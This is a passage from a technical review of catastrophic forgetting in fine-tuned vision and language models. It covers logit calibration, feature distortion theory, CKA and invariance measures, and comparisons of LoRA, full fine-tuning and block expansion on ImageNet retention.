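| ResNet-50, ImageNet-S | 23.4% → 5.3% | 29.6% → 55.2% | 32.4% → 49.4% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-S | 21.9% → 19.3% | 27.3% → 56.9% | 30.5% → 49.2% |

Both networks show the same pattern, but the transformer's ordinary accuracy fell much less than the ResNet's. On ImageNet-R, the transformer lost 12 points and the ResNet lost 22, although both reached about 82% on the fine-tuned classes. The gap on ImageNet-S is harder to interpret because the transformer learned the fine-tuned classes less well (73% against 81%), so it may have lost less accuracy because fine-tuning changed it less.

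The bias arises because each training image raises the logit of its own class and lowers the others. Absent classes have no training images, so training only lowers their logits. Mai and colleagues found that the absent classes' rows in the head all moved in nearly the same direction, which preserved the differences between them. Rows for the fine-tuned classes also grew longer. Giving all rows equal length raised absent-class accuracy on Office-Home only from 22.4% to 29.8%, so the directions of the rows also contribute to the bias.

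Mai and colleagues use a simple two-layer linear network to partly explain why features can improve even for classes that fine-tuning leaves out. When a training step changes the features of one image, it moves the features of similar images in a related direction. If training on dog sketches improves their features, it may also improve the features of wolf sketches.

### Correcting the logits

The remedy is to add one constant, γ, to the logit of every absent class. This kind of correction is called calibration. It needs no retraining, but someone has to choose γ without any images of the absent classes.

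Mai and colleagues tried two ways of choosing γ. In the "logit gap" method, they used the fine-tuning images to calculate the average logit of the wrong fine-tuned classes and that of the absent classes, and set γ to the difference. In "pseudo cross-validation", they held out some of the fine-tuned classes, fine-tuned a model on the rest, and picked the γ that best balanced accuracy on the two groups. For comparison, they also chose γ using the test images, which gives an upper limit that users could not count on reaching in practice.

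Each cell shows overall accuracy, with accuracy on the absent classes in brackets.

| Model | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.6% (23.8%) | 58.3% (57.4%) | 63.8% (65.5%) |
| Fine-tuned | 43.3% (3.5%) | 62.8% (39.1%) | 53.5% (22.4%) |
| Best method of Tu and colleagues | 47.5% (23.1%) | 63.8% (43.5%) | 72.0% (66.6%) |
| Fine-tuned, logit gap | 55.9% (30.5%) | 66.8% (48.2%) | 65.0% (44.9%) |
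| Fine-tuned, pseudo cross-validation | 57.1% (54.0%) | 57.4% (67.8%) | 72.2% (63.1%) |
| Fine-tuned, γ chosen on test images | 60.8% (47.6%) | 69.3% (62.8%) | 72.7% (66.9%) |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 71.1% (69.8%) | 80.6% (81.3%) | 82.1% (82.9%) |

Adding a single number, γ, recovers most of the accuracy that the absent classes had lost on Office-Home, and on the ImageNet variants it raises their accuracy well above the pretrained model's. The main weakness is that γ is hard to choose. Pseudo cross-validation worked well on two benchmarks but chose too large a value on VTAB, where overall accuracy fell below that of the uncorrected model. The logit-gap method improved overall accuracy every time but recovered less on the absent classes. Even with the best γ, the models score about 10 points lower than one fine-tuned on all the classes.

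The feature test also weakens the case for freezing the head during fine-tuning, which Tu and colleagues had recommended. Freezing the head raised ordinary accuracy on the absent Office-Home classes from 22.4% to 43.4%, but Mai and colleagues found that it made the features worse. Nearest-class-mean accuracy on those classes was 69.5% with a frozen head, compared with 73.7% before fine-tuning and 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that training still pushes down the logits of the absent classes, and with the head fixed it can do so only by changing the features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* derives a similar pressure mathematically for a head that old and new classes share.

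### Where calibration is not enough

Some losses don't show up in the averages. Nearest-class-mean accuracy on the absent classes fell slightly in two of the six Office-Home pairs and three of the eight VTAB datasets. The largest drop was 3.6 points, on Oxford Flowers. On Describable Textures, Acc(absent/absent) fell by 3.1 points.

The clearest exception was iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs whose test images were taken later than its training images. Ordinary accuracy on the absent species fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. Acc(absent/absent) also fell, from 33.9% to 27.3%, so the model had become worse at telling the absent species apart. Adding the same constant to all their scores can't repair that. Nearest-class-mean accuracy barely changed (32.0% to 31.8%), which suggests that the features were still good and that the mismatch between them and the head was more complicated than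 a constant offset. Mai and colleagues blame seasonal changes and animal migration, which made the later images differ from the earlier ones.

Fine-tuning on a group of related classes, such as the 118 dog classes in ImageNet-S, produced smaller gains than fine-tuning on a random selection, because learning to recognise sketches of dogs helps less with trucks and televisions.

### When the features lose information

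Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues obtained a much less encouraging result with the ImageNet vision transformer that had learned Cars, Flowers, Aircraft and Birds in turn. They trained linear probes on the final models using the full training data. If the only problem had been that the old heads no longer matched the features, the probes should have restored ImageNet accuracy to about its original 79.1%.

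| LoRA rank | ImageNet accuracy with a probe | Average over all five datasets with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 64.6% | 68.9% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 67.8% |
| 16 | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| 32 | 49.8% | 61.1% |

The probe at rank 32 scored 29.3 points below the original accuracy. The true loss from damaged features could be somewhat larger or smaller, because the researchers did not report a probe on the untouched model, so this figure compares a new probe with the original head. Comparing the same kind of probe across ranks avoids this problem. It scored 21 points lower at rank 32 than at rank 1, and that difference must come from the features.

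Some of the forgetting still came from heads that no longer matched the features. At rank 32, the tasks' own heads averaged 56.3% over the five datasets, while the probe averaged 61.1%, even though it had to choose among the classes of all five datasets at once. At rank 1, the probe did no better than the heads.

### Why the two studies disagree

Mai and colleagues found that features mostly improve, while Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that they deteriorate. Their experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain the disagreement.

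One difference is that the absent and fine-tuned classes share a head in Mai's models, so any image can be assigned to either group. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues gave each task its own head, so an ImageNet photograph could never receive a label from the Cars dataset. The bias that Mai and colleagues corrected could not occur there, and adding a constant to all 1,000 ImageNet logits would not change any prediction.

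Evidence from continual learning supports this explanation. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls the drop in accuracy at a model's output "shallow forgetting" and the drop in probe accuracy "deep forgetting". In one experiment, a ResNet with only ten features learned CIFAR-100 in four stages while revisiting 5% of the old images. With a shared head that gained new classes at each stage, shallow forgetting was 52.3 points and deep forgetting was 26.2, so a probe could recover half of the loss. With separate heads, the figures were 18.5 and 14.9, so most of the loss was in the features. Ten features is unusually few, but the main experiments showed the same contrast between shared and separate heads.

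The new tasks also differ. Mai's models learned familiar classes in a new style, and features that help with sketches of 500 classes are likely to help with sketches of the other 500. There is no similar reason to expect features that separate 196 kinds of car to help with dog breeds. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also trained on four datasets in a row, and Boschini's nearest-neighbour results suggest damage can build up from one stage to the next.

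The two studies also used different test images. Mai and colleagues tested on sketches and renditions, where the pretrained models started at about 24% and had room to improve. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tested on the original kind of photograph, where their model started at 79%. A model could improve on sketches while getting worse on photographs. Mai and colleagues state that they did not require their models to maintain performance on the original images, so their results don't show that source-task accuracy, as measured in the old-head retests, survives fine-tuning.

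The last difference is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Mai and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, in which a small gradient produces a small step. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients, so even weights with small gradients can move by about the full learning rate. They also used a far higher learning rate than Quercia and colleagues, who saw much smaller ImageNet losses.

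Mai and colleagues compared six optimisers on Office-Home, using four learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. They scored each model by its accuracy on both groups of classes over the whole range of γ, so a biased head alone would not lower the score. SGD gave good results at every setting. Adam and similar methods did noticeable damage at badly chosen settings but matched SGD when the learning rate and weight decay were small enough.

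These experiments do not show how much each difference contributes. Repeating the four-dataset sequence at a lower learning rate, with a probe before and after, would isolate the effect of the optimiser settings. Until then, Mai's result should be taken to apply only to gentle fine-tuning on familiar classes. Training a model on a series of unrelated tasks will probably cause some loss in the features.

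### Lost and hidden knowledge

Knowledge is hidden when the features still contain it but the classifier head no longer uses it, and lost when the features no longer contain it. Most experiments show a mixture of the two.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8% to zero. Training a new linear head on the frozen backbone restored it to 41.5%, about three-quarters of the original. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on new facts also store part of their bias towards new answers in the output layer.

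Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, looked for individual visual patterns, such as furry animals or red objects, rather than whole classes. They trained small ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, one task at a time. For each task they also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the features as a larger set of patterns, few of which are active for any one image. After training on later tasks, many of the patterns seemed to have vanished. They then used images from the old task to fit a linear map from the new features back to the old ones, which recovered a large share of the patterns. A simple nonlinear map did no better. Some patterns stayed missing, and they became harder to recover as the number of later tasks grew.

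Recovering hidden knowledge can take a lot of old data. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that revisiting a few stored images during training was enough to keep the old classes separable in the features, but keeping the head accurate took far more stored images. A few images form tight clusters that many different boundaries separate perfectly, but most of those boundaries are wrong for the wider range of images the model will be used on. A user who refits an old head from a small sample is likely to have the same problem.

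Hidden knowledge doesn't help the people who rely on a model until someone makes the repair. Tu and colleagues tested CLIP on six pairs of similar-looking fungi, each with one toxic and one harmless species. CLIP mistook 46.7% of the toxic ones for harmless before fine-tuning, and 96.7% after fine-tuning on the harmless species alone. Tu and colleagues' own method reduced this only to 83.3%, still far worse than before fine-tuning.

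## Theory and internal measurements of why fine-tuning causes forgetting

Retests and probes measure how much a model has forgotten. To explain why it forgets, researchers study how fine-tuning changes its weights and features. The simplest theory starts with the source loss, the error score that pretraining reduced. This score falls as the model gives more probability to the correct answers on the source task.

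### How changing the weights raises the source loss

Pretraining ends near a low point of the source loss. The slope there is close to zero, so the loss rises mainly because it curves upward as the weights move away. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, approximate the rise as

rise in source loss ≈ ½ · Δᵀ H Δ

Here Δ is the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and the Hessian, H, is a table of the loss's curvature for each weight and each pair of weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity as half the squared length of Δ, multiplied by the curvature in the direction of Δ.

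In a hypothetical model with two weights, the source loss curves 100 times more sharply along the first weight than along the second. If the weights change by a and b, the loss rises by ½(100a² + b²).

| Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Length of change | Rise in source loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.183 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
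| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A change of length 0.1 in the weights can increase the loss by 0.005 to 0.5, depending on its direction. Doubling the change in the first weight quadruples the resulting increase in loss. The second weight can change ten times as much as the first for the same increase in loss.

Weights in a real network also interact. If the output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both may increase it a lot.

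Fine-tuning on cars moves the weights in whatever direction improves car classification, even if the ImageNet loss rises steeply in that direction. A low LoRA rank restricts updates to a few directions, but the loss may rise steeply in those too. *PLATE* (2026) derives an upper bound on forgetting from the loss's highest curvature along any permitted update, and recommends permitting only updates that avoid steep directions. Steep directions are hard to find without the source data.

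### How well the formula predicts forgetting

Mirzadeh's group tested the idea on small networks that learned two tasks in turn, both made from handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. Some training settings, such as randomly switching off units, lead to gently curved minima. Networks trained with these settings on neither task forgot twelve times as much as networks trained with them on both. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) fine-tuned language models on one task after another and found that the curvature after the first task accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting.

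These results link curvature to forgetting but don't show whether the formula predicts the right amount. Watts and colleagues tested this on language models with 60 million weights, fine-tuned on computer code. They put each run's weight change into the formula and compared the predicted source loss with the measured loss. The predictions were close at low learning rates, but at higher rates the formula increasingly overestimated the loss. It was also less accurate for models pretrained on more text. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) similarly finds that quadratic approximations predict language-model training well over short periods.

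The vision experiments suggest how far off the formula can be. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues used a learning rate fifty times that of Quercia and colleagues. If this had moved the weights fifty times as far in the same directions, the formula would predict 2,500 times as much forgetting, but the measured drops in accuracy differed only about ninefold. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap, as may the fact that accuracy can't fall below zero, whereas loss can rise without limit. Still, the formula is more useful for identifying which changes are harmful than for predicting how far accuracy will fall.

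### Why larger learning rates cost more

According to the formula, doubling the size of a single training step quadruples the forgetting it causes. A lower learning rate may still not reduce forgetting over a whole run, because training can take more steps and end up just as far from the original weights.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, therefore compared models at equal fine-tuning loss. They fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion weights, at several learning rates and tested them on six general tasks. At the same loss, the models trained with higher learning rates did worse on these tasks.

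Rofin and colleagues also measured how far each model's features rotated during fine-tuning. They found the main directions in which the features varied, then measured the average angle between these directions before and after fine-tuning. At equal loss, models trained with higher learning rates had larger average angles, and most of the difference arose early in training.

The explanation is that a larger step rotates the features roughly in proportion to its size, but the loss improves less than proportionally. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 3 units and rotates the features by 1 degree, while a step of size 2 lowers it by 4 units and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 12 units then takes four small steps, with up to 4 degrees of rotation, or three large steps, with up to 6 degrees.

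Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task. They compared models by their loss on the fine-tuning examples, so their experiments don't show how low the rate can be before performance on new examples suffers.

The advice also applies only to the later stage of training. Mirzadeh's group call a high learning rate a "double-edged sword" because it tends to lead a network to a gently curved minimum during the first task, but moves the weights further from that minimum during the next task.

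*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that full fine-tuning causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimiser as pretraining, because that optimiser's updates suit the curvature of the loss around the pretrained weights. If this holds for vision models, Mai and colleagues' good results with SGD may not carry over to a model pretrained with Adam.

### Feature distortion

The quadratic account treats the network as one long list of weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) considers the backbone and head separately. It aims to explain why full fine-tuning can do worse than head-only training on out-of-distribution tests, where the target classes appear in a different style or setting. For example, a model that learned from sketches might have to classify photographs. The paper does not study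 retention of the source task.

In their explanation, the new head starts with random or zero weights, so its early errors are large. Full fine-tuning reduces these errors by changing the head and the backbone together. The backbone changes only along directions that occur in the training images. The head adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

Kumar and colleagues prove this for a two-layer linear network:

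prediction = vᵀBx

The matrix B turns an input x of d numbers into k features, and the head v combines them into one output. Training minimises the squared error. Every update to B is a combination of training inputs, so Bu never changes for any direction u perpendicular to all of those inputs.

In an invented example with two inputs, the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained backbone already computes this sum as its single feature, so the ideal head weight is 1. In every training example, x₂ is zero. The table shows where training ends if the steps are extremely small. The correct prediction in each of the last two columns is 1.

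| What is trained | Head weight, start → end | Final feature | Prediction for x = (1, 0) | Prediction for x = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0 → 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Everything | 0 → 0.79 | 1.27x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0.79 |
| Everything | 3 → 2.85 | 0.35x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 2.85 |
| Head first, then everything | 0 → 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Full fine-tuning fits the training data perfectly and still gets (0, 1) wrong. A lower learning rate wouldn't help, because the steps are already as small as they can be.

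The example also suggests which source images a model will forget. Suppose the source task was the same sum, and we reattach the old head, with its weight of 1, to the feature 1.27x₁ + x₂. The head now gives 1.27 instead of 1 for (1, 0), but it is still correct for (0, 1). It fails on the source inputs that resemble the target data. Similarly, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that a transformer fine-tuned on cars forgot ImageNet's sports cars most.

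The general proof mainly assumes that the pretrained features are close to ideal, that the training inputs leave some directions of the input space uncovered, and that the test inputs include some of those directions. Kumar and colleagues give the example of 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training inputs that cover 5,000 directions. Under these assumptions, full fine-tuning has out-of-distribution error throughout training, so stopping early can't remove it. If the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on ordinary target images, because head-only training can't correct the features.

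### Results on ten datasets

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on real images, fine-tuning on six datasets and running ten out-of-distribution tests. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Ordinary target images | Out-of-distribution images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head-only training | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

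Head-only training beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose images closely resemble those of the original datasets. Most of the experiments used a ResNet-50, but the four tests based on ImageNet used a CLIP vision transformer. The transformer's accuracy on artistic renditions was 52.4% after full fine-tuning and 70.6% after head-only training.

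Head-only training's advantage over full fine-tuning also depends on good pretrained features. With features from an older method that scored 10% worse on ImageNet, full fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar kinds of animal, scoring 71% against 66% for head-only training.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the accuracy gap. In the linear model, features stay fixed along directions missing from the training data. In the ResNet-50 trained on 17 animal categories, features moved an average distance of 0.0188 for ordinary test images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution ones. This difference is in the predicted direction but small. Mai and colleagues found that in a deep network, training on one kind of image also changes the features of others, often for the better.

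### Training the head first

The remedy that follows from the theory is to train the head alone until it fits, then train all the weights. By then the errors are small, so the backbone receives only small corrections. In the animal experiment, this moved the features about one-twentieth as much as ordinary full fine-tuning did. It also takes little extra computation. Kumar and colleagues prove that it avoids distortion only when the pretrained features are perfect, where head-only training would already be enough.

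Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to transformers, using an approximation that holds while the weights stay near their starting values. They found that head-first training also protects features by making the head's weights larger. A feature must move by 0.5 to raise a logit by 1 if the head weight is 2, but only by 0.1 if the weight is 10. Large head weights can make the model's probabilities unreliable, but dividing all the logits by a suitable constant corrects this without changing the predicted classes.

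Tomihari and Sato tested the theory on text classification. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) addresses forgetting more directly by deriving a formula for the pretraining loss after LoRA fine-tuning. The formula applies to a simplified attention model in the high-dimensional limit.

Neither Kumar's group nor Tomihari and Sato retested their fine-tuned models on the source task. Head-first training changes the features less, which is a good reason to expect less forgetting, but someone who needs the ImageNet classes would still need to test the model on them.

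### Comparing features with CKA

Kumar's distances have a limitation as a measure of change. If fine-tuning merely rotates all the features together, every distance can be large even though the images keep the same positions relative to one another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), ignores such rotations:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

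X holds the features before fine-tuning and Y the features after it, with one row per image. The average of each column is subtracted first. The symbol ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (The formula printed in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), an early study to use CKA on forgetting, mistakenly squares both terms in the denominator.)

An equivalent way to calculate CKA is to make a table for each model showing how similar every pair of images is, then measure how well the two tables agree. CKA is 1 if the tables match up to a constant factor and 0 if they are unrelated.

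Boschini and colleagues used CKA to compare their ResNet-18 with its pretrained state as it learned CIFAR-100 in stages. Most layers changed little, but the last group changed considerably. In the nearest-neighbour test, accuracy on the pretraining data fell, which was evidence that the change was harmful. CKA alone could not have shown this, because features can change without any loss of accuracy, and CKA can stay nearly the same even when accuracy falls.

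In the earlier example of a cat-and-dog classifier whose two features swap places, the old head gets every answer wrong, yet CKA is exactly 1 because the swap doesn't change the similarity between any two images. Conversely, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how moving the features of a single image can lower CKA from 1 to almost zero while the classes remain just as separable.

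Intermediate CKA values also have no intuitive meaning, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out, so a CKA of 0.8 does not imply that a model has kept 80% of anything. Rofin and colleagues tried CKA first, found it too noisy during fine-tuning, and then turned to angles. In vision transformers, *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) found that CKA followed the general trend but missed differences in how individual features changed.

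### Which image changes a vision transformer ignores

*What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (Merlin, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) measures how many of a model's invariances survive fine-tuning, which is more specific than measuring overall similarity. A layer is invariant to a change in an image if the change leaves its features almost the same. For example, a layer might produce nearly the same features whether a dog is on the left or the right of the image.

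For each layer, their method has three steps:

1. Take 500 images and, for each one, generate another image that gives nearly the same features in the pretrained model.
2. Pass both sets of images through the fine-tuned model.
3. Use CKA to compare the features of the two sets.

A score of 1 means that the fine-tuned model also treats the paired images alike. Merlin and colleagues define forgetting as 1 minus this score. They measure learning the same way, but generate the pairs with the fine-tuned model and test them on the pretrained one. A high learning score means that the fine-tuned model has invariances that the pretrained model lacked.

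They applied this to a 12-layer vision transformer with 32-pixel patches. When an ImageNet model learned to classify CIFAR-100, its learning and forgetting scores correlated at 0.97. When it learned to reconstruct CIFAR-100 images instead, the correlation was 0.88. Both scores measure disagreement between the same two models, so a layer that changes a lot is likely to score high on both. The correlations therefore don't establish that the model had to give up old invariances to gain new ones.

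After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, CKA showed almost no change in the earliest layers, while the invariance scores showed about as much change there as in the later ones. Some invariances had also moved to earlier layers. Those in layers 6 to 12 of the pretrained model most closely matched those in layers 4 to 8 of the fine-tuned model. Comparing each layer with its original version can therefore make an invariance look lost when it has only moved.

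Merlin and colleagues did not retest ImageNet accuracy, so their forgetting score does not measure lost accuracy. A model might stop ignoring an image change that never occurs in ImageNet photographs, which would raise its score without causing new errors on ImageNet.

### Freezing weights to find the cause

Similarity measures show where a network changed, but the part that changed most may not have caused the forgetting. A more direct test is to freeze one group of pretrained weights, fine-tune the rest, and measure how much less the network forgets.

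*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports this experiment on language models. It traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the rows of weights used to score each possible next token. The affected rows belong to tokens that rarely appear in the fine-tuning data. They resemble the head rows for absent classes in the experiments by Mai and colleagues.

Adding a constant often repaired those image models, but editing the altered rows of the language models after fine-tuning reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, and protecting those rows during training worked better.

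This cause can't explain the losses in the old-head retests, where the head never changed. In a language model, old and new abilities share one output layer, so both the backbone and the output layer can contribute to forgetting.

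## Controlled comparisons of accuracy gained and accuracy lost

Comparing fine-tuning methods takes two numbers for each model: its accuracy on the target task and the accuracy it has kept on the source task. Every combination of method, learning rate, training time and other settings produces one such pair. The learning-forgetting frontier is the upper edge of all these pairs:

frontier(a) = the highest source accuracy of any setting that reaches target accuracy a or better

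A setting is on the frontier if no other setting beats it on one task without doing worse on the other.

One run of a method gives one pair, which proves only that the method can do at least that well. A different learning rate might have kept far more source accuracy at almost no cost on the target task. In this invented example, a researcher tries method A at three learning rates and method B at one:

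| Setting | Target accuracy | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, low rate | 86% | 74% |
| Method A, medium rate | 88% | 70% |
| Method A, high rate | 88.5% | 35% |
| Method B | 88% | 66% |

A researcher who keeps the run with the best target accuracy will report 35% retention for A, and B will look far better. At the medium rate, A equals B on the target task and retains 4 points more on the source task, so choosing A's run for an extra half point of target accuracy reverses the ranking.

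### What a DINO model loses by learning CIFAR-100

Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues compared ten ways of adapting the same backbone to CIFAR-100. The backbone was a DINO vision transformer (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) pretrained on ImageNet without labels. They measured retention with the k-nearest-neighbour test on ImageNet-1K, which doesn't need a classification head for the old task.

The last column of the table divides the ImageNet points lost by the CIFAR-100 points gained, both relative to head-only training.

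| What they trained | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Points lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head only | 80.57% | 76.11% | – |
| Top three blocks | 84.56% | 74.15% | 0.5 |
| Everything | 88.13% | 25.24% | 6.7 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 87.91% | 66.82% | 1.3 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 88.27% | 65.99% | 1.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 87.84% | 65.06% | 1.5 |
| One added block | 82.72% | 75.75% | 0.2 |
| Two added blocks | 86.70% | 75.54% | 0.1 |
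| Three added blocks | 88.58% | 74.61% | 0.2 |
| Four added blocks | 89.09% | 72.28% | 0.4 |

Head-only training leaves the backbone unchanged, so its ImageNet accuracy of 76.11% is also the original model's. Full fine-tuning gained 7.56 points on CIFAR-100 and lost 50.87 on ImageNet, or 6.7 points lost for each point gained. LoRA at rank 8 gained slightly more on CIFAR-100 (7.70 points) and lost 10.12 on ImageNet. Adding three blocks gained 8.01 points and lost 1.50.

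Among these ten runs, the frontier consists of head-only training and the four versions with added blocks. The model with three added blocks beat full fine-tuning and every LoRA model on both tasks. It also beat the model with retrained top blocks on both tasks, although the two have the same number of trainable weights (21.3 million). The number of trainable weights alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

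The ratio in the last column is an average over all the added blocks, so it can hide how much ImageNet accuracy was lost for the final gain on CIFAR-100. Going from three added blocks to four gained 0.51 points on CIFAR-100 and lost 2.33 on ImageNet. That is 4.6 points lost per point gained, ten times the average for four blocks, and it is the relevant ratio for a user who already has three blocks and is considering a fourth.

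Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues summarise each row by the mean of its two scores, which weights CIFAR-100 and ImageNet accuracy equally. By that measure, head-only training (78.34%) beats LoRA at rank 8 (77.13%). A user who cares mostly about the new task would prefer LoRA.

### How an added block starts without changing the model

Block expansion, which adds new blocks to a model, comes from work on language models. The researcher freezes the original blocks, inserts a copy of the last block after every few of them, and trains only the copies and the new head. To add three blocks to a model with twelve, the researcher inserts a copy after every fourth original block.

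An ordinary copy would process the features a second time and change the output. To prevent this, the researcher sets two linear layers in the copy to zero. This works because each of a block's two parts, self-attention and the small network, adds its result to its input:

output = x + W · h(x)

Here W is the part's last linear layer and h(x) is everything the part computes before it. If W is zero, the part outputs x. When W is zero in both parts, the new block passes its input through unchanged, so the expanded model gives exactly the same features as the original.

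Training can still begin at once because the gradient for W depends on h(x), which isn't zero, since the rest of the block is a copy of trained weights. As with LoRA, the protection applies only to the first step. Once W changes, the new block affects the model's output for ImageNet photographs as well as CIFAR images.

The 2024 experiments don't show why added blocks forgot less than LoRA. One possible reason is that LoRA alters the attention in all twelve blocks, while added blocks leave the original blocks unchanged and alter only the features passed between groups of them. When only one block is added, it comes after all twelve, so the original blocks receive the same features as before.

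The method makes the model permanently larger. Three extra blocks increase the depth by a quarter and the computation for each image by a similar amount, whereas a LoRA correction adds no depth or computation once the user has merged it into the weights. But a user can switch the added blocks off and get the original model back.

### How the choice of checkpoint affects the comparison

For each method, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, trained for 10,000 steps and measured target accuracy every 500 steps. They kept the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy and tested it on ImageNet. Each method therefore had up to 60 candidate models (three rates times 20 checkpoints), and the table gives the source accuracy of only one.

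ImageNet accuracy played no part in choosing the checkpoint, so full fine-tuning may have produced one with a much better balance between the two tasks. For example, a checkpoint with 87% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on ImageNet would have been passed over for the one with 88.13% and 25.24%. The table doesn't show the best tradeoff full fine-tuning can achieve, because it reports the result of tuning for the target task alone.

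Their test of the learning rate suggests that this matters. With added blocks, a high rate gave about the same CIFAR-100 accuracy as a low one but reduced ImageNet accuracy by 10%, especially in models with more added blocks. That is close to the loss they recorded for LoRA. So the same method can look excellent or mediocre at retention depending on the learning rate, even though the rate hardly affects accuracy on the target task.

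The paper's abstract reports a loss of "over 70% accuracy" on ImageNet after ten steps of fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, but no table contains the measurement, and the text doesn't specify whether the loss is absolute or relative. Under both readings, ImageNet accuracy after ten steps was lower than the 25.24% measured at the selected checkpoint, after at least 500 steps. Either the model regained some of its ImageNet accuracy later in training, or the ten-step run used harsher settings.

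### Repeating the comparison with one learning rate

Akbarian Bafghi, Bagwell and colleagues (2025), in *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation*, ran similar experiments, always using SGD, a peak learning rate of 0.005 and 5,000 steps. To save time, they ran the nearest-neighbour test on only 100 ImageNet classes. This is easier than testing on all 1,000 because each image has fewer wrong classes it could be assigned to, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

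With the Base model and CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning again cut source accuracy sharply, from 87.84% to 42.50%. LoRA kept 87.68%, a loss of 0.16 points, and reached higher target accuracy (89.23% against 86.05%). It used rank 128 and corrected six matrices in every block. The 2024 experiments had corrected two matrices at ranks of 16 or less and lost about 10 points. The much larger correction caused much less forgetting, so something other than size must explain the difference. The most likely explanations are the training recipe and the easier test.

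They also fine-tuned a smaller DINO model (ViT-S/16) on six datasets. Its source accuracy beforehand was 87.2%.

| Target task | Target accuracy: head only | Target accuracy: everything | Target accuracy: LoRA | Source accuracy: everything | Source accuracy: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 97.4% | 98.5% | 36.6% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 37.3% | 85.1% |
| Food-101 | 77.8% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
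| Oxford Flowers | 93.0% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 46.2% | 86.6% |
| Oxford Pets | 92.3% | 84.9% | 92.5% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Describable Textures | 68.6% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 78.7% | 85.3% |

On Flowers, Pets and Textures, full fine-tuning did worse on the target task than head-only training. Full fine-tuning can always come close to the head-only result by barely changing the backbone, so a shortfall of 3 to 7 points probably means the settings were wrong for it. These are the three smallest datasets, so overfitting may have contributed, but a learning rate of 0.005 also looks too high for training every weight. If the learning rate was too high, the table overstates how much source accuracy full fine-tuning has to lose.

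### Does switching off LoRA corrections help?

The main purpose of the 2025 work was to test a method that trains LoRA corrections but switches most of them off. Each correction gets a trainable score s, and the weights become

W' = W + I(s) · AB

where I(s) is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute scores, pushes the scores down, so a correction stays on only if it helps the target task enough. (The on-off function has no useful slope, so training uses a substitute gradient.) The DINO model has 72 possible corrections, six in each of twelve blocks.

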